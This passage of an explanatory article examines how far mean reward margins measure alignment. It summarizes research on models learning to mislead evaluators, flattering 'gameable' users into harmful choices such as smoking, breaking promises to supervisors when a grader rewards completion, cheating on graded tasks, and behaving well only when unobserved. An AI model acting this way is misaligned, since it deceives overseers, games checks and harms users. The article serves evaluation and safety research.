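| RM-Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% |
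| InternLM2 20B | 79.9% | 77.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 84.1% | 62.9% |

Suppose a policy differed from its base model only by deleting necessary caveats from legal answers like these. GRM-Llama would score the policy's answer above the base model's in up to 79% of comparisons, even though every answer was worse. The policy's margin would probably be positive too, though that also depends on the size of the score differences.

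The reward models failed on different flaws, which helps an evaluator who uses several. When flawed answers claimed unsupported authority, the smallest Skywork model preferred the sound answer only 34% of the time, while the larger InternLM2 model did so 98% of the time. *HARVE* also describes a way to repair a reward model without retraining. The method estimates which directions in the model's internal state separate flawed answers from sound ones, then removes those directions from the final scoring layer. This raised the share of correct preferences on the targeted flaws by an average of 21 points. An evaluator could recompute a margin with the repaired model to estimate how much of it came from those flaws.

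A simpler check is to recompute the margin on prompts where the trained model and the base model wrote answers of similar length. If most of the margin disappears, the difference in length is a likely cause, although those prompts may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Equal reward and unequal quality in image generation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, included a direct human comparison of image models at equal reward. They trained the image model FLUX.1 to render requested text correctly. The reward was how accurately a text-recognition program could read the result. They compared their own method, GDRO, with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, and stopped one Flow-GRPO run at the same reward as GDRO. Then 21 people picked the best image in each of 20 sets. The shares below leave out ties.

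| Model | Reward | Best match to the prompt | Best overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, equal reward | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, longer training | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |

GDRO and the shorter Flow-GRPO run had the same margin of 0.29 over the original model, but people chose GDRO's images about twice as often on both questions. The model with the largest margin did worst in these comparisons. Flow-GRPO had learned to make the text large and upright, which made it easier for the recognition program to read but crowded out the rest of the picture. People called the trained models a tie on text accuracy 83% of the time.

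The sample of images was small, and the researchers were testing their own method. A recognition program also measures much less than a reward model trained on preferences. The study did include such a reward model, UnifiedReward, which scores images from 1 to 5. It gave GDRO the better style score, consistent with people's choices. For how well the images matched the prompt, it scored the shorter Flow-GRPO run (3.29) slightly above GDRO (3.28) and the original model (3.26), but people chose that run's images least often of the three.

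## How far does mean reward measure alignment?

Mean reward measures only part of what developers mean by alignment. Even if the reward model had none of the errors described so far, and its score for every response matched average human preference, a higher margin would show only that people like the model's answers better on average. The answers could still be false in ways people don't notice, disastrous on rare occasions, or bad for a minority of users. The model might also behave well only because a grader rewards it.

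"Alignment quality" could mean preferred answers, honest answers, few severe failures or acceptable motives. Mean reward measures the first directly and the others only so far as they affect people's preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. Human aims have many dimensions and a reward has one, so very different behaviors can get the same score. The paper gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

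### Whose preferences does the average describe?

Suppose half of a model's users want short answers and half want long, detailed ones. Here are the margins of three invented models over the same base model, according to each group's own preferences:

| Trained model | Users who want short answers | Users who want long answers | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, same length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
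| More accurate, much shorter | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Same accuracy, much shorter | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The first two models have the same margin, but the second leaves half of the users worse off than with the base model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users who want long answers would choose the second model's response over the base model's only 12% of the time. In the last row, the groups' preferences are exact opposites, so the mean doesn't change even though every user would notice a difference.

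A reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons may not learn the average reward. Suppose 60% of people favor answer X over answer Y by 2 units, and the other 40% favor Y by 4. The average reward is then 0.4 higher for Y. But the first group picks X in 88% of comparisons and the second group in 2%, so X wins 54% of the pooled votes and a Bradley–Terry fit puts X ahead by 0.14. The second group's stronger preference has little effect on the fit because doubling the margin from 2 to 4 only raises agreement within a group from 88% to 98%. "Average human preference" can therefore mean the average of people's rewards or the reward that best fits their pooled votes, and the two can rank answers differently.

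*Personalized RewardBench* measures how well current reward models predict what a particular user wants. It contains 2,830 questions on art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the second kind about 1.5. Both kinds averaged above 4 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

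The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash itself, picked the answer that suited the user 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ordinary reward models that output a single score ranged from 49% to 75%. They were given only the question and the answer, so they could not score the same answer differently for two users. They still did better than chance, partly because some of what a user asks for is what most people like. It may also have helped that the rejected answers were slightly worse in general (4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0).

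Methods designed for personalization did no better, at 49% to 68%. But the benchmark has only one question per user, which handicaps methods that learn a person's taste from several questions. For now, the more dependable remedy is to collect preferences separately from identifiable groups and report a margin for each.

### A failure too rare to move the mean

Suppose one answer in 10,000 from a trained model is 20 points worse than usual, for instance because it would injure anyone who followed it. These failures lower the mean reward by $20/10{,}000=0.002$. If each model's scores vary independently with a variance of 1, and an evaluator samples one response per model on 5,000 prompts, the standard error of the margin is $\sqrt{2/5000}=0.02$, ten times the effect. Detecting a difference of 0.002 would take about two million prompts. The 5,000-prompt test has a 61% chance of containing no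 failures, but a service that answers a million questions a day would produce about a hundred failures in that time.

Evaluators need far less data to detect rare failures by counting them than by measuring their effect on mean reward. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses on average, a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. If a test finds none in $n$ responses, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, which for 5,000 responses is one in 1,700. Evaluators can find failures sooner by using prompts chosen to provoke them, but the failure rate on those prompts doesn't describe ordinary use.

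If a failure scores 20 points lower and happens once in 10,000 answers, it reduces mean reward by 0.002, and a gain of 0.003 on ordinary answers makes up for it. Such a small reduction is appropriate only if the failure really is just 20 points worse. Few developers would accept occasional injuries in exchange for slightly friendlier wording, so the failure is presumably much worse than that on the scale they care about. Comparison data can't be used to determine how much worse, because they barely distinguish one very large difference from another.

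One alternative is to report the lower end of the reward distribution. The quantile $Q(p)$ is the reward that a share $p$ of responses fall at or below. The tail average is the mean reward of the worst share $p$:

$$T(p)=\frac1p\int_0^p Q(t)\,dt.$$

At $p=1$ the tail average is the ordinary mean. If a model's rewards are otherwise normal with a standard deviation of 1, the failure described above lowers the average of the worst 5% by about 0.04, of the worst 1% by 0.18 and of the worst 0.1% by 1.7. The 5% quantile hardly moves, because a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the responses below it are. But a tail average only reflects failures that appear in the sample. The worst 0.1% of 5,000 responses is five responses, and most samples of 5,000 would miss the failure.

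Stochastic dominance compares whole reward distributions rather than single points on them. Model A first-order dominates model B if $Q_A(p)\ge Q_B(p)$ for every $p$. A then has no more responses below any given reward than B does, so anyone who prefers higher rewards should choose A. Second-order dominance requires only that A's tail average be at least as high as B's for every $p$. Anyone who is risk-averse should then choose A, meaning anyone for whom an extra unit of reward matters less the better the answer already is.

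Two of the idealized methods from the earlier comparison, an exponential tilt with $\lambda=1$ and a policy that keeps only the top 38.1% of base responses, both have a margin of 1.00. However, the worst 5% of responses average −1.06 under the tilt and 0.33 under the cutoff. The tilt has a higher 95th percentile, 2.64 against 2.07, so neither policy first-order dominates the other. The cutoff does second-order dominate the tilt, so a risk-averse user should prefer it even though the means are equal.

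Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how badly each pair of models violates it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They combined eight automatic metrics into one score per response and compared language models on 5,000 samples from an instruction-following dataset. Flan-T5, an older Google model, ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last by both orders of dominance, and it was the riskiest model by tail averages. Rankings based on ChatGPT's scores largely agreed with the dominance rankings.

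That example is stronger evidence against the win rate than against mean reward, because a model that second-order dominates another can't have a lower mean. The relaxed test also gives little weight to very rare failures. If a trained model gained one unit on every answer except the one failure in 10,000, its violation score against the base model would be far below one in a million. Dominance is useful for detecting mistakes that affect a few percent of answers, but evaluators have to look for the rarest ones directly.

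Nitsure and colleagues also point out that the standard deviation is a poor measure of risk, because training that only adds excellent answers raises it too.

### Approval without correctness

People sometimes prefer a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $a$ the share of correct answers that evaluators accept and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The approval rate is then

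$$pa+(1-p)f.$$

Training can raise approval by raising either $p$ or $f$. If half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point increase in $f$ raises approval by 12 points without making the model more accurate.

Average approval can rise without any gain in correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether the models had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Both tasks take longer to check properly than the evaluators had, so the result is weak evidence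 about answers that people can verify at a glance. The models are also old by now.

A more recent paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), tests whether models learn to please users at the users' expense. The researchers used GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward was a Llama model's prediction of how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rated answers by short-sighted wishes, such as wanting an excuse to drink. GPT-4.1 mini then scored how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behavior.

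The trained model gave two users different advice about smoking, and both answers could earn a high satisfaction score. When a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin, the trained model called the idea smart and told the user to go for it. A new parent, who sounded cautious about a friend's suggestion to smoke for stress, got advice about relaxation techniques and seeing a doctor.

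High reward didn't require harmful advice, though, so the experiment directly tests what mean reward leaves out. In the setting where the model acted as a life coach, the Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters ended training with similar rewards. The 4B model selectively encouraged harm in gameable users even more than the two smallest models did, while the 7B and 14B models did this much less. Many of the larger models' highest-scoring answers were safe, and Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that these answers scored well because of their tone and personalization.

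Across the 11 models, larger models tended to show less selective harm in life coaching (rank correlation −0.84), but more when a general-purpose assistant advised on harmful actions (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). Most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would go wrong. One exception was a sycophancy test. Models with safer scores on it before training tended to show less harm in the advice setting (−0.87).

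The users were simulated, and an 8-billion-parameter model estimated their satisfaction, so the harm rates may not carry over to real people. But in an earlier experiment by Williams and colleagues, which Eshuijs and colleagues built on, harmful behavior emerged reliably even when only a few users were susceptible to exploitation, because the models learned to target them.

### Equal reward for different reasons

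A model can do what its developers intend, or it can do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two policies give the same answers and have the same margin. Their answers differ when the grader makes a mistake or when nobody is grading. Researchers call the second policy reward-seeking. Because scores can't reveal it, they have to look for it by changing what the model predicts the grader will reward.

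Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, which implied that the grader rewards one way of writing code and that users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often the code has feature $f$ when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, the measure is

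$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model's behavior follows the grader. The test needs a second party because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. The team put the information in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt, or recognize that it is being tested.

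The measurements used neutral features, such as single or double quotation marks, and were averaged over 14 coding evaluations. As the run progressed, the checkpoints increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law used as a control. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its task. The documents say either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

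| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An evaluator who tested only the second condition would conclude that further training had made the model more honest, since broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. An evaluator who tested only the first would conclude the opposite. A mean score from either condition would be accurate for that condition but misleading about the other.

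The method passed some checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps favored the party each model was trained to please. In a model that Redwood Research trained to cheat on tests, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap moved far less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. However, the study covers mostly coding, and the o3 checkpoints are not the released product. The study also doesn't distinguish a model that treats reward as an end from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

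The trend may not be general. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that every reward margin comes with more reward-seeking, though one null result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

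In a toy policy that Soubki and colleagues trained with GRPO, reward depended only on the quality of an action. Even so, traits that accompanied high quality became more common, and traits that accompanied poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. The same reward function can therefore promote different traits, depending on what accompanies good answers in the starting model.

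*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this kind of accounting into a framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework breaks the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures that cause it, and the team tested it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, with the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough.

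A hypothetical example shows why the variety of training environments matters. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each update in which a strategy helps adds 0.01 to its log-odds. In a single environment, a narrow trick and general reward-seeking both gain 10 in log-odds, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments and the trick works in only one, the trick gains just 0.1. Reward-seeking still gains 10, which would raise it from 0.01% of responses to 69%.

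Reward-seeking could beat narrow tricks because it works in every environment, but so does doing the task as intended. Reward-seeking therefore has an advantage over honest work only where graders reward something other than what developers wanted. Flawed graders are common enough for this to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

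### When the mean is enough

Mean reward is still a reasonable measure for everyday use. Scoring 10,000 responses with a reward model takes little computation and no human labor, so developers can repeat it at every checkpoint with the same prompts and the same scale. It can also detect small improvements. With 5,000 prompts and the standard error of 0.02 given above, a true improvement of 0.1 is five standard errors. If people instead voted once on each pair of responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the better model would win about 51.9% of the votes, and reaching the same certainty would take roughly 18,000 votes.

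Mean reward measures alignment best when a program verifies the answers and all errors are about equally bad. On a set of arithmetic problems, no answer can be 20 points worse than another, people's tastes don't affect the score, and a confident tone earns nothing. In other verified tasks, it's easy to overlook that some errors are worse than others. Code that fails its tests scores zero whether or not it also deletes the user's files, even though deleting them does more harm.

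Verified rewards are also comparable only when they come from the same problems. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing training problems for reinforcement learning in mathematics. The run with the lowest training reward (0.265) had the best accuracy on GSM8K's school problems (85.8%). The run with the highest (0.775) did worse on a competition test than a run trained on randomly chosen problems. Across all runs, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18. The rewards weren't comparable because each run was scored on its own problems, and some sets were much harder than others.

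### What to report beside a margin

A reward margin needs to be paired with other measures that can change when it doesn't. These measures cover the aspects of alignment discussed above and add to the checks from earlier sections, such as a held-out reward model and tests of forgetting and variety.

| Companion measure | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Margin for each group of users, with the lowest stated | Gains for some people at the expense of others |
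| Average reward of the worst 5% and 1% of answers, for both models | A bad tail behind a good mean |
| Number of severe failures, number of answers tested and an upper limit on the rate | Failures too rare to affect any average |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept | Approval without correctness |
| Behavior when the apparent grader is absent or wants something else | Good conduct that depends on grading |

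The first two measures need no new responses, only more detailed reporting of scores and of who supplied the preferences. Evaluators should calculate each measure for the base model too. A trained model that accepts 3% of dangerous requests has improved if its base model accepted 30%, but has got worse if the base model accepted none.

Severe failures are the one case where the absolute rate matters as much as the change. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat to pass a check. Over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Gray Swan argues that the target should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat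 each day. An agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once at the lower rate and a 98% chance at the higher one.

Testing the grader's influence takes the most compute of these measures, because the method from Højmark and colleagues requires fine-tuning two extra copies of the model for every comparison. A test that needs less compute is to run the same tasks with and without a visible grader and compare the results. A difference is a clear warning, but finding none is weaker evidence, because a capable model may recognize both versions as tests.
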